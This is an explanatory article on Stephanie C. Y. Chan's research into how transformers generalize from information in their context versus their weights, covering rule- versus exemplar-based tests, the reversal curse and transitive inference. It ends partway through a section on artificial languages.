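# Stephanie C. Y. Chan on how transformers generalize from context and from weights

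## How can one tell whether a model generalizes by rules or by examples?

Stephanie C. Y. Chan is a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind who studies in-context learning, the ability of an AI model to use information that appears only in its input. She has a doctorate in computational neuroscience. She studies trained models much as a cognitive scientist studies the mind, by running experiments on their behavior.

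Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of items, usually words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. Its prediction depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Training sets them through gradient updates. In each update, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the prediction error, then shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. The context is the input the model receives when someone uses it.

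In-weights learning means storing information in the weights through gradient updates during training. In-context learning means using information in the input to make a prediction, without changing the weights. Suppose a bakery posts a notice that it now closes on Tuesdays. A developer can take a pretrained language model, already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tune it, or train it further, on a small dataset that includes the notice. This changes the weights, and the model may then answer a question about Tuesday without the notice in its input. Alternatively, a customer can paste the notice above the question. This doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts without that information.

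Experimenters often separate the two modes with Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn 20 times. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reuses a setup that Chan and her co-authors devised in 2022, in which each input consists of eight image-label pairs followed by a query image. The in-context learning test uses characters absent from training and reassigns their labels in every sequence, so the model can learn the right label only from the context. The in-weights learning test uses familiar characters with their usual labels but leaves the query's character out of the eight pairs, so the model has to recall the label from training.

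Learning from labeled pairs is the best-studied kind of in-context learning, but there are many others. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that covers any family of sequences in which earlier material helps, in a non-trivial way, to predict later material. A family qualifies if the best possible predictor with the whole history has a lower expected error than the best possible predictor with only the current item and its position. (Including the position rules out tasks such as reciting one fixed sequence.) Training on such sequences should produce some form of in-context learning. The definition includes following a written instruction, responding to a prompt that casts the model as a master translator, and working out what "it" refers to in a sentence about a trophy that is too big for a suitcase. The experiments on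 rules and exemplars concern classification from labeled examples, a small part of this range, so their results need not carry over to instructions or role prompts.

### Rules and exemplars in psychology

Examples alone never determine how to treat a new case. If every green object has been a diamond and every purple one a circle, a green circle could be grouped with the green diamonds or with the purple circles. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data equally well. Nobody can read this tendency directly off the weights of a large network, so Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, turned to cognitive psychology, where researchers have long had to infer hidden preferences from behavior.

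Rule-based generalization classifies a new item using the fewest features that explain the examples seen, while exemplar-based generalization uses the item's similarity to those examples across all features.

For exemplar-based generalization, Dasgupta and colleagues cite a 1963 study by Roger Shepard and Jih-Jie Chang, in which people learned to sort colors into categories. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, explain that the study used colors because people find hue, brightness and saturation hard to separate, so they should have little choice but to judge by overall similarity. Models based on similarity alone fit the results reasonably well. Similar models had failed in 1961, when Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins used objects that varied in shape, color and size, which people can easily attend to one at a time. Nosofsky and Palmeri later gave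 the 1961 problems to 288 participants, with colors in place of shapes. One problem, which depended on exactly two of the three features, had originally been easier than three problems with less regular rules. With colors, it was harder than two of those three, as similarity models predict. How people generalize therefore depends partly on how easily they can separate the material into features.

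The usual reference for rule-based generalization is a 1986 paper by F. Gregory Ashby and James Townsend, whose general recognition theory grew into decision bound theory. In this theory, a person learns a boundary that divides the space of possible stimuli and responds to a new item according to which side it falls on. Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021), in *How do we generalize?*, review a 2012 experiment by Casale and colleagues that supports a separate rule mechanism. Participants applied the boundary to stimuli well outside their training range when they could easily put it into words, but their learning failed to transfer when they could not.

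Later work suggests that people can use both methods but tend to favor one. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, describe a task in which participants learned to predict one number from another. The true relation was V-shaped, and training covered only the part near the point of the V. All participants could fill in values within that range, but only some extended the arms of the V beyond it. The others kept their predictions near the values they had seen in training. In their own study, which used five strategy tasks and three memory tasks, Herzog and Goldwater found a general tendency toward rules or exemplars that was unrelated to working memory. People may still switch when a strategy works poorly for them, and the size of the training set also affects which strategy they use.

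Neither method is always better. With only a handful of examples, there may be too little evidence to form a rule, so similarity to a known case is a sensible guide. Similarity also helps with rare cases. Someone who remembers one penguin will recognize the next, even though the rule that birds fly would exclude it. Rules do better when an irrelevant feature correlates with the label. The slides for Grant, Griffiths and Dasgupta's 2022 paper give the example of telling dogs from cows when the background may be a beach or grass. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a classifier that weighs every feature may misclassify a cow on a beach.

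### Three training conditions and one query

The protocol of Dasgupta and colleagues uses objects with two features. In their main illustration, color determines the label and shape is a distractor. Green objects are "daxes" and purple objects are "feps", invented words with no prior associations. A learner trains in one of three conditions and then must label a green circle, a combination that none of the conditions includes.

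| Condition | Training examples | Rule learner's answer | Exemplar learner's answer | What people typically answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond = dax; purple circle = fep | either | either | fep, going by shape |
| Zero-shot | green diamond = dax; purple diamond = fep | dax | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond = dax; purple diamond = fep; purple circle = fep | dax | either | dax |

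In the cue-conflict condition, color and shape predict the label equally well, so the answer shows any preference for one feature over the other. People tend to name objects by shape from childhood on. Rule learners and exemplar learners have no built-in preference for either feature.

The zero-shot condition is a baseline that tests whether a learner has learned to use color at all. The query is a green circle, and circles are new to the learner. Both methods lead to "dax". The rule learner goes by color, and the exemplar learner finds that the query shares a color with the green diamond and nothing with the purple one.

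Partial exposure adds a purple circle. This changes nothing for a rule learner, since "fep" now covers both shapes and color still explains every example. But an exemplar learner now has a stored fep that matches the query in shape, which conflicts with a stored dax that matches it in color. Dasgupta and colleagues say people typically follow the rule here, but they ran no participants, so the last column of the table gives expectations from earlier psychology, not new measurements.

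The measure of exemplar bias follows from these contrasts:

exemplar bias = zero-shot accuracy − partial exposure accuracy

A perfect rule learner scores 1 − 1 = 0. A perfect exemplar learner with no feature preference scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because it is right half the time once the purple circle has appeared. Dasgupta and colleagues measure feature preference separately, as cue-conflict accuracy minus 0.5.

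They first tested the measure on points on a plane, using methods whose behavior they already knew. A linear classifier, which can draw only a straight boundary, showed no exemplar bias. A Gaussian process, which predicts from closeness to the training points, showed a large one. Small neural networks fell in between, with more exemplar bias in the wider ones.

The exemplar bias could be large on real data. In one test, a small network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the distractor was whether a review contained the word "film". Accuracy fell from 84 percent in the zero-shot condition to 30 percent under partial exposure, an exemplar bias of 0.54. Indifference between the two labels cannot push accuracy below 50 percent, so part of the drop must have another cause. The word "film" was probably easier for the network to learn than the sentiment, as its cue-conflict accuracy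 of about 20 percent indicates. To separate this feature preference from exemplar bias, Dasgupta and colleagues compared several pairs of facial attributes in a larger test on photographs of celebrities. They estimated that some exemplar bias would remain even for a pair with no preferred feature.

The experiments with photographs also showed that more varied training data can make a model worse on a combination it hasn't seen. A network had to tell men from women, with blond hair as the distractor. When its training data contained no blond people, it classified blond men correctly 75 percent of the time. When the data included blond women but still no blond men, this fell to 60 percent.

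Partial exposure creates a correlation between shape and label (0.58, where 1 is perfect), so the measure might only reflect sensitivity to correlation. To test this, Dasgupta and colleagues built other training mixtures with exactly the same correlation, and most of the drop in accuracy disappeared. The correlation coefficient therefore can't fully explain the drop. But this control is weaker than it first appears, because the other mixtures contained some examples of the exact combination in the query, up to a quarter of one class in the photographs, which makes the query easier for any learner.

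### Working through the partial exposure test

In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested transformers in the partial exposure condition, using a more abstract notation. The first feature is A or B and the second is X or W. The model receives AX and AW with one label and BW with another, and has to label BX. For the colored shapes, A is purple, B is green, X is a circle and W is a diamond.

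The simplest rule that fits the examples is that the first feature decides. BX begins with B, so it gets BW's label.

The standard way to add up similarities for an exemplar learner comes from Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*. Each feature on which two items differ multiplies their similarity by a number between 0 and 1, and the evidence for a label is the sum of the query's similarities to all stored examples with that label. Medin and Schaffer took the multiplication from earlier work on similarity and context in other kinds of task. They noted that it also fits an intuition about everyday concepts, that one important difference can outweigh many resemblances. A mannequin looks like a person in many respects, but nobody takes it for one. The arithmetic that follows is an illustration, not a measurement of any model, and sets the multiplier at 0.1.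 Izydorczyk and Bröder (2021), in *Exemplar-based judgment or direct recall*, use that value to illustrate a learner that discriminates sharply between examples.

- AX differs from BX in the first feature only, so its similarity is 0.1.
- AW differs in both features, so its similarity is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
- BW differs in the second feature only, so its similarity is 0.1.

The evidence adds up to 0.11 for the label shared by AX and AW, and 0.10 for BW's label. If the learner chooses in proportion to the evidence, it gives BW's label about 48 percent of the time, whereas a rule learner always gives it. With a milder multiplier of 0.5, the figure would fall to 40 percent, still far from the rule learner's 100 percent.

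The near-tie assumes that each example appears equally often. In their main runs, Chan and colleagues showed BW twice as often as the others to make the two labels equally common. If every copy counted separately, BW's label would total 0.20 against 0.11, and even a pure exemplar learner would choose it about 65 percent of the time. Chan and colleagues found the same pattern without the repetition, so their results do not depend on it.

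Attention is another complication. Medin and Schaffer allow the multiplier to vary from feature to feature, and a learner that ignores the second feature would have a multiplier of 1 there. AX and AW would then each have a similarity of 0.1 to BX, and BW a similarity of 1. The learner would choose BW's label 83 percent of the time while still relying only on stored examples. Strictly, the test measures how many features go into the decision, and Dasgupta and colleagues accordingly treat rules and exemplars as the two ends of a continuum. It cannot show whether the learner stores the examples or an abstract rule.

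An even split between two labels could also come from guessing, so Chan and colleagues added a third label with its own examples. A model that picked labels at random would choose the third label about a third of the time, while a model that compared BX with the examples would rarely choose it.

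## What did the 2022 experiments find?

Chan, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues gave transformers the partial exposure test in two versions, one for information in the weights and one for information in the context. Small transformers trained from scratch generalized by rules from their weights and by exemplars from their context. Large pretrained language models, which the team tested only in context, generalized partly by rules. The short paper, *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, dates from October 2022 and appeared at a workshop on memory at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Dasgupta, who had co-designed the test before joining DeepMind, and Chan contributed equally.

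### Small transformers trained from scratch

The small models had 12 layers and were trained and tested only on artificial data. Each stimulus was a list of 64 numbers, 32 for each of its two features. Each feature came in ten classes, and examples of a class varied at random around a typical list of numbers, so two AX items were similar but not identical. The two features were equally easy to learn, so the models were not pushed toward one by a difference in difficulty, as the networks trained on film reviews and photographs were.

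Chan and colleagues trained each model to predict the label of a query stimulus that followed 12 stimulus-label pairs. They trained each model for 200,000 steps, repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the results over the second half of training.

To test in-weights learning, the researchers kept the labels fixed throughout training, so AX and AW always had one label and BW always had another. The pairs in the context were random and didn't help with the query, so a model could reduce its error only by storing the labels in its weights. When the researchers then tested the models on BX, which they had left out of training, the models gave BW's label in every run, as a pure rule learner would.

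To test in-context learning, the researchers first had to train models to use their context, which they did with a different kind of sequence. Each sequence had three classes of stimulus, with four examples of each, and a query from one of the three. The classes and their labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorizing labels didn't help. One sequence might pair GH with 0, SQ with 1 and RD with 2, with SQ as the query, and a later one might pair SQ with 2. After this training, the researchers put AX, AW and BW in the context with their labels, added examples of a third label, and used BX as the query. The models chose AX's label and BW's label equally often, as an exemplar learner would.

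Chan and colleagues argue that this preparatory training favored neither method, because rules and exemplars solve its problems equally well. But during that training, the context always included examples of the query's own class, whereas BX has none. The models were therefore rewarded for finding a match and never practiced answering without one. The in-weights models were trained directly on AX, AW and BW, where the second feature is a poor guide to the label, so they could learn to disregard it during training. The two versions of the test thus differ in what the models practiced as well as in whether the information was in the context or the weights.

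In a third condition, the researchers trained another set of models on partial exposure sequences, with BW's label as the correct answer for BX. The stimuli and labels again changed from sequence to sequence, so the models still had to read them from the context. On new sequences, every run gave the rule-based answer. This confirms that practice matters and that the even split is not a fixed property of how transformers use context.

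This result doesn't show that the models had learned to look for rules. In the sequences that Chan and colleagues describe, the first feature always decides the label, so a model could succeed by always comparing first features, without working out from the examples which feature matters. Similarity could also influence answers that follow a rule. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* (Brumby and Hahn, 2017) discusses experiments in which people who knew a perfect rule made few errors, yet answered faster when an item resembled the training examples.

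The models split evenly between the labels even though they were shown BW twice. Exemplar models in psychology often count how many times a learner has seen each example. In *Model-based fMRI reveals dissimilarity processes underlying base rate neglect*, for instance, O'Bryan, Worthy and colleagues (2018) gave examples of common diseases three times the weight of rare ones, matching how often participants had seen them. Under that weighting, the second copy of BW should have tilted the answers toward its label. A learner that considers only the closest match for each label would split evenly, since AX and BW each share one feature with BX however many copies there are. The small models may have worked more like that than like the standard summed-similarity model. Chan and colleagues saw the same pattern without the repetition but gave no separate figures, so the repetition may still have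 shifted the answers modestly.

### Pretrained language models

The language models had 70 billion, 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, or weights. They had learned from text, so the researchers described the stimuli in words and used invented labels. One prompt stated that a red triangle is "hib", a blue square is "fep" and a red square is "hib". It gave each statement six times, in shuffled order, and ended with an unfinished sentence about a blue triangle.

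Color determines the label in this prompt. Both red shapes are "hib", so a rule learner calls the blue triangle "fep". An exemplar learner could give either answer, because the blue triangle has the same shape as one "hib" example and the same color as one "fep" example. If the red square were labeled "fep" instead, shape would determine the label and the rule learner would answer "hib".

| Condition | Red triangle | Blue square | Red square | Rule learner on the blue triangle | Exemplar learner on the blue triangle |
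|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | hib | fep | absent | either | either |
| Color decides | hib | fep | hib | fep | either |
| Shape decides | hib | fep | fep | hib | either |

The word "either" assumes no preference between color and shape, which is a safe assumption for the artificial stimuli but not for words. A model that always went by color would pass the color test without having learned anything from the red square. The control measures this preference by leaving the red square out, which turns the prompt into the cue-conflict condition. The red square is the right item to omit because it has neither feature of the blue triangle. Adding it should barely affect an exemplar learner, but it tells a rule learner which feature matters. Chan and colleagues therefore measured rule-based generalization as a difference:

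rule-ness = share of answers that follow the deciding feature − share that follow the same feature in the control

Suppose a model goes by color in 60 percent of its control answers and in 80 percent once the red square shows that color decides. Its rule-ness is 0.2, and it could not have been above 0.4 because the model started at 60 percent.

In the control, the 70-billion-parameter model favored color over shape. This surprised the researchers, because people tend to extend names by shape. They suggested that the way people use descriptions in conversation might explain the result, but left the question open. Compared with the control, the model went by color more often when the red square made color decisive, and by shape more often when it made shape decisive, so it was partly rule-based in both directions. The researchers found the same pattern with each of four wordings, such as "red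 circle" and "a circle that is red", and averaged the results.

Larger models were more rule-based. The 7-billion-parameter model was less rule-based than the largest one, and the smallest showed almost no difference from its control, as a pure exemplar learner would. But a model that picked one of the two labels while ignoring the examples would also show no difference. This prompt lacked the third label that the artificial test used to detect such guessing, so the smallest model may have compared the blue triangle with the examples or made little use of them.

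Later work on other models supports Chan and colleagues' decision to run a separate control for each model size. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with sets of 16 examples in which two features predicted the label equally well, then tested them on cases where the features disagreed. On reviews, both versions generally relied on sentiment rather than length or the presence of a particular word. On questions about pairs of texts, the original version tended to use shallow cues such as shared words, while a version trained to follow instructions used the meaning. A preference can therefore vary with both the material and the model.

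Si and colleagues also added examples that broke the tie between the two features. On average, this moved the answers toward the intended feature by 9 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model and the feature. This partial shift resembles that of the 70-billion-parameter model, but the task was easier because, with two binary features, any example that breaks the tie must have one of the combinations that appear in the test, whereas the blue triangle never appears in the partial exposure prompt.

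Two features of the language-model test could bias its results, in opposite directions. First, the published prompts repeat all three statements equally often, so the red square's label, which is always the wrong answer under the rule, appears twice as often as the other label. Si and colleagues list a bias toward the majority label among the known biases of in-context learning, and it would have made the models look less rule-based than they were. Second, the models sometimes answered with a word that was neither label, especially for combinations missing from the prompt. Chan and colleagues compare this to the expectation that a new thing has a new name. If adding the red square made such answers rarer, the share of rule-based answers could rise even in a model that had learned no rule.

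### Does training on language explain the shift?

Chan and colleagues proposed that language favors rule-based generalization and that large models are better able to learn it. Language has what they call sparse, rule-like structure, in which a few features determine what comes next. For example, an English speaker can usually form the past tense of a new verb by adding "-ed", whatever the verb means. A model trained to predict billions of such sequences might learn to look for the deciding feature in its context, which would counteract the exemplar bias that the small transformers showed.

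The experiments are compatible with this account, but none of them isolates language as the cause. The small models became rule-based after training on sequences in the same format as the test, with the rule-based answer as the target. This shows that training can change the bias, but not whether ordinary text does. A closer test would train small models on artificial data that has the suspected property of language but a different format from the test, and then give them the partial exposure test.

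The evidence on scale is mixed too. Rule-ness rose with size across three language models, but it did not rise when Chan and colleagues gave the small transformers more layers, more attention heads or more classes of stimulus. They suggested that these models may still have been too small, or that scale may help only in combination with the right training data. The second explanation fits their hypothesis well. But the larger language models could also have scored higher because they follow prompts better in general, which would make them more responsive to the red square even if rules in language played no special role.

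The team also did not test the language models on information in their weights, which would have required retraining them on controlled data at great expense. The full contrast between weights and context therefore comes only from the small transformers. The 2022 results show that in-context generalization in the language models was partly rule-based, but not whether it was more or less so than generalization from weights. Later researchers used fine-tuning to study that comparison.

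There is some evidence on how a language model generalizes from its weights, and it does not favor rules. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-J, whose training data is public, turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", while those in "-ive" and "-ous" vary. The researchers invented 50 adjectives for each of these endings and checked that none occurred in the training data. They compared GPT-J's choices with the predictions of a rule model and an exemplar model, both fitted to the same data.

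The two models matched GPT-J equally well on the regular endings, so the variable endings were needed to show which method GPT-J used. For adjectives in "-ous", the best exemplar model agreed with GPT-J about 70 percent of the time and the best rule model about 66 percent. For "-ive", the figures were 69 and 66 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. For the invented word "pepulative", the rule model predicted "-ity" from the ending, but GPT-J favored "-ness", as did the exemplar model that counted how often each word occurs. Among the word's close neighbors, "manipulativeness" appears 1,544 times in the training data and "manipulativity" 26 times.

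The margins are modest, but Hofmann and colleagues also found that the frequency of individual words affected GPT-J's preferences even for the regular endings, which a general rule would not predict. The study weakens the premise that learning from language always favors sparse rules. It does not directly contradict the idea that language makes in-context generalization more rule-based, because it concerns word formation and information in weights.

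### The conflict with earlier results on standard networks

The 2022 contrast is harder to reconcile with the paper that introduced the test. In that paper, Dasgupta and colleagues found that standard neural networks, which learned entirely in their weights, tend to be exemplar-based. But the small transformers were wholly rule-based when they learned in their weights. Chan and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

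The difference in scoring cannot explain why the studies' results differ, because a model that always gives the rule-based answer would show no exemplar bias on the earlier measure either. Model size is also an unlikely cause, since Dasgupta and colleagues varied the depth and width of their image networks and found no systematic effect on exemplar bias. Feature preference explains part of the bias with film reviews and photographs, but it cannot explain all of it, because some small networks showed exemplar bias even on points in a plane, where neither feature had an advantage.

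The earlier study included no transformers, but Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) found in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* that image-processing transformers also partly memorized combinations of features when learning in their weights. They call this a memorization leak. In one task, networks learned to add the values of two pictured items and then had to add pairs they hadn't seen. The networks had learned the right pattern, but their answers were too close to zero because part of what they had learned applied only to the training pairs. The leak was smaller when the two items were farther apart in the image and when training covered more combinations.

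Both conditions might explain why the small transformers looked more rule-based. The two features occupied separate halves of each stimulus, while features such as hair color and sex overlap in a photograph. The training also included a third label whose examples also varied in the second feature, which gave the models more evidence that this feature does not decide the label.

A small calculation based on Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory illustrates another reason clean stimuli could matter. They study kernel models, which predict from similarity to the training items but learn how much each item should count. Let *s* be the similarity of two items that share one of their two features, on a scale from 0 for items with nothing in common to 1 for identical items. If a network represents the two features entirely separately, *s* is 0.5. The more it treats each combination as a unit, the closer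 *s* is to 0.

Code the label of AX and AW as −1 and the label of BW as +1. Fitting the three training items exactly requires weights that satisfy three equations:

- for AX: *w*(AX) + *s* × *w*(AW) = −1
- for AW: *s* × *w*(AX) + *w*(AW) + *s* × *w*(BW) = −1
- for BW: *s* × *w*(AW) + *w*(BW) = +1

BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW, so its score is *s* × (*w*(AX) + *w*(BW)). Solving the equations gives:

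score of BX = 2*s*² / (1 − 2*s*²)

With *s* at 0.5 the score is 1, the full rule-based answer. At 0.4 it is 0.47, and at 0.2 only 0.09. The score is positive in each case because AW makes AX's label easier to predict and BW's harder. Training compensates by giving BW more weight than AX, which moves the prediction for BX toward BW's label. Showing BW twice would change nothing, since the model already fits it exactly.

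Without noise in the stimuli, a learner of this kind would choose BW's label every time, even with a score of 0.09. Noise would often push a score that low below zero and produce the other label. The small transformers could therefore have a perfect record despite a good deal of memorization, which would show up in tests with film reviews or photographs. Each feature in their stimuli consisted of 32 numbers, which would let a network average out much of the random variation. In the earlier test with points in a plane, each feature was a single noisy number.

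The amount of training may also have contributed. The small transformers were trained on 6.4 million queries (200,000 steps with 32 sequences each), whereas the film-review network had about 21,000 training reviews and the image networks had at most about 40,000 photographs. Dasgupta and colleagues found exemplar bias with datasets of those sizes, but their results do not show whether it would persist after much longer training on cleaner data. Training the small transformer on film reviews, or a standard network on the 64-number stimuli, would help to separate these explanations, but Chan and colleagues report neither experiment.

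The contrast also depends on the task. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) report nearly the opposite pattern in *Curriculum effects and compositionality emerge with in-context learning in neural networks*. They found that networks limited to in-weights learning failed on new combinations of features, while prior training on rule-like tasks made in-context learning sensitive to rules.

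## Does new information generalize better from context or from weights?

Three later comparisons had different results. A large language model drew more correct conclusions from invented facts when they were in its context than after fine-tuning on them. In small transformers trained from scratch to rank items, information in the weights generalized better than information in context. On artificial languages, fine-tuning did better than learning from context when the test came from the training language, and the two did equally well on altered versions of that language.

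### Invented facts in a large language model

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested in-context and in-weights learning in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using the same invented facts for both. Chan contributed equally with the first two authors. To test in-context learning, the researchers put the training documents into the prompt. For the largest datasets they used only an eighth of the documents, because many facts appeared more than once and long contexts caused interference. To test in-weights learning, they fine-tuned the model for 200 to 1,000 steps. They then checked which of several possible answers the model gave the highest probability.

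| Dataset | Example of a training statement | Test | In context | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" | name the person from the description | near ceiling | near zero |
| Nonsense comparisons | femp are more dangerous than glon | compare glon with femp | somewhat better | somewhat worse |
| Syllogisms | all glon are yomp; all troff are glon | relate troff to yomp | much better | a little above chance |
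| Knowledge structure | gruds are a type of abmes | several kinds of inference | moderately better overall | above chance on reversals |

The celebrity dataset comes from a 2024 paper by Berglund and colleagues on the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to produce "B is A". For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description. A second group appeared in both orders. The test gave descriptions from the first group with four names to choose from, so random guessing would score about 25%. The fine-tuned model scored near zero because it always preferred names that had followed a description in training, and the correct names never had.

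That habit does not fully explain the problem. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) also trained the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce names from the dataset without any description, so every name had been a training target. Fine-tuning on the facts still failed, even with 16 attempts per question.

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure to what training rewards. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" makes "Aristotle" more likely after "Plato taught", but it doesn't require a link from Aristotle back to Plato, so the weights may never acquire one. With the sentence in its context, a model can apply what it already knows about reversing relations. The researchers compare this with classic experiments in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. The rats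 learned where the food and water were, although this was of no use to them at the time, and later went straight to whichever they needed. Putting the relevant training example back into a model's context overcame many of these failures.

The advantage of context was smaller for the nonsense comparisons, perhaps because the words were nonsense. When the team replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, in-context performance on that dataset also fell significantly. In the syllogism test, where the model chose among six possible statements, fine-tuning may have helped a little through word association. Training on "all X include Y" and "all Y include Z" could make "all X include Z" more likely without any logic, but this shortcut fails for most forms of syllogism.

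The richest test was the knowledge structure, which had 110 categories of animals and objects, arranged as in the real world but with invented words, and was described in 2,200 short articles. The wrong answers were true of other categories, so the model couldn't succeed by picking familiar words.

Here fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals. Other facts can also suggest the answer. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which suggests that eagles are birds. Categories for which training gave only the parent category remained difficult with both fine-tuning and context, and context helped little.

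With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, learning from context did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on some tests, including the syllogisms in the knowledge structure. The choice of examples also matters. In *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026), well-chosen examples in context gave a normalized gain of 48.6 percent on problems retold with a different story, compared with 3.0 percent for fine-tuning on worked solutions. Randomly chosen examples made the model perform worse than it did with no examples.

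The main experiments in the 2025 study used one model. Lampinen and colleagues argue that the results should extend to others, because earlier work found both the reversal failure and successful in-context reversals in several models. The nonsense words kept out knowledge from pretraining, but they may have made the context harder to use, so the advantage of context could be larger with ordinary words.

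### Adding the model's own inferences to its training data

If a model can draw a conclusion in context but not from its weights, one remedy is to have it draw the conclusion before fine-tuning and then train on the result. Lampinen, Chaudhry, Chan and their co-authors did this in four steps:

1. They prompted a language model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence. From "trillips are taller than zax", for example, it could produce "zax are shorter than trillips".
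2. They put the whole training set into the context, picked out one document and asked for everything that followed from it in combination with the others.
3. For most datasets, they split the documents into single sentences and made each one a separate training example. If an earlier sentence already makes the next one easy to predict, the model learns less from it.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the original data and the new inferences together.

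The remedy worked about as well as context on the celebrity reversals and often did better on the knowledge structure. It uses more computing power during training, but the model no longer needs the documents in its input.

Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two separate knowledge structures but generated extra inferences for only one. On the other, the method was no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The extra data taught the model particular conclusions, but it did not teach the model to reverse facts in general or change how it used other facts.

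They had more success training the model to reason at length before answering, rewarding it for correct answers. This skill carried over to the second structure. Reasoning helped most when the model could reach an answer by combining several stored facts, and on some of these tests the model did almost as well as it did with the documents in context. Reasoning was less reliable for pure reversals. To identify a celebrity, the model recalled one name after another and checked each against the description stored with it. This often failed, because the right name might never come up and the model was unreliable at checking.

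### Rankings learned from neighboring pairs

Chan and four co-authors found the opposite pattern in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu et al., 2025). They studied transitive inference, which means concluding that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B ranks above C.

Their small two-layer transformers learned to rank seven Omniglot characters, A to G. Each query showed two characters, and the model had to pick the higher-ranked one. During training, the two were always neighbors in the ranking. A model could succeed in training by memorizing these pairs, so its answers on more distant pairs reveal its inductive bias.

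For in-weights learning, the ranking stayed the same throughout training and the context contained irrelevant pairs. The models ranked the items in distant pairs correctly more often than chance, and did better the farther apart the items were in the ranking. People and animals show the same distance effect. The network's main pattern of activity arranged the pairs by how far apart their items were and in which direction.

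For in-context learning, the ranking changed with every sequence, and the context listed all the neighboring pairs with their answers. The models answered correctly on neighboring pairs but were at chance on pairs such as B and D. They did better on pairs that included A or G, but this doesn't require transitive inference, because A is always the higher item in the context and G is always the lower one. A model can learn to recognize these two ends.

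These models relied on an induction circuit, a mechanism that matches and copies items in the context. It is built from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. Heads in the first layer attend to the previous item, which links each answer to the pair before it. Heads in the second layer find the answer whose pair matches the query and copy it. The context contains B with C and C with D but not B with D, so a query about B with D has no matching pair and the circuit has no answer to copy.

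The researchers disabled second-layer heads to check that the circuit mattered. Removing one matching head at a time had little effect, since the others could compensate. Removing one head that did little matching had a larger effect, seemingly because it passed on essential information. When they kept only that head and one other, accuracy depended on how strongly the other head matched the query to the right answer.

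The models did learn transitive inference in context when training included distant pairs, though without the distance effect. More surprisingly, they also showed transitive inference after training on a different task, in-context linear regression. Each context in that task gives example inputs and outputs related by a new linear function, and the model predicts the output for another input.

A linear function gives each item its own contribution to the answer, which amounts to a position on a line. Suppose the correct output is +1 when the first item ranks higher and −1 when it ranks lower. If the seven items are equally distinct, the linear solution with the smallest weights that fits every neighboring pair gives A to G the values 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3. The prediction for any pair is then a difference:

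score = value of the first item − value of the second item

Neighbors score 1, B against D scores 2, and A against G scores 6. The distant pairs follow from the neighboring ones without extra training. Noise is also less likely to change the sign of a larger score, which would explain the distance effect. After the regression training, the researchers found no induction circuit, and the network's activity again arranged pairs by distance.

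They then looked for a similar effect in pretrained language models. Each prompt contained pairwise comparisons that ranked 20 items, followed by a yes-or-no question about two of them. Some rankings matched the real world (a whale is larger than a dolphin, and a dolphin is larger than a goldfish), while others reversed or shuffled the real order. The models did best when the ranking matched the real world. Geerts and colleagues suggest that the models were using knowledge in their weights. But a model may recall that whales are larger than goldfish, so this result doesn't show that it inferred the order from neighboring pairs.

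The researchers also told the models to imagine the items on either a number line or a circle. A circle doesn't support transitive inference, because moving far enough around it leads back to the start. The number line worked better in every model except the smallest, mainly on the reversed and shuffled rankings. The main text of the 2026 revision gives the number of models as seven, but the appendix lists nine, and the smallest model in the main text is not among them. The number-line prompt implies that the items form a single order, so the result shows only that models can use such a hint. They might not treat the order as transitive without it.

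### Artificial languages

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared the two modes on 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. The models had to learn artificial languages whose "sentences" were strings of digits, letters or rare tokens. A grammar generated each string through several levels of rules. One low-level rule, for instance, produced either "3 1" or "1 2 3" with equal probability. The models received only example strings, without instructions.

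The researchers tested whether a model assigned higher probability to correct strings than to strings with a single error. A score of 0.5 means that the model did no better than chance, and 1 means that it separated them perfectly. The researchers didn't compare the raw probabilities of correct strings under fine-tuning and in-context learning, because fine-tuning changes the weights and in-context learning changes the input.

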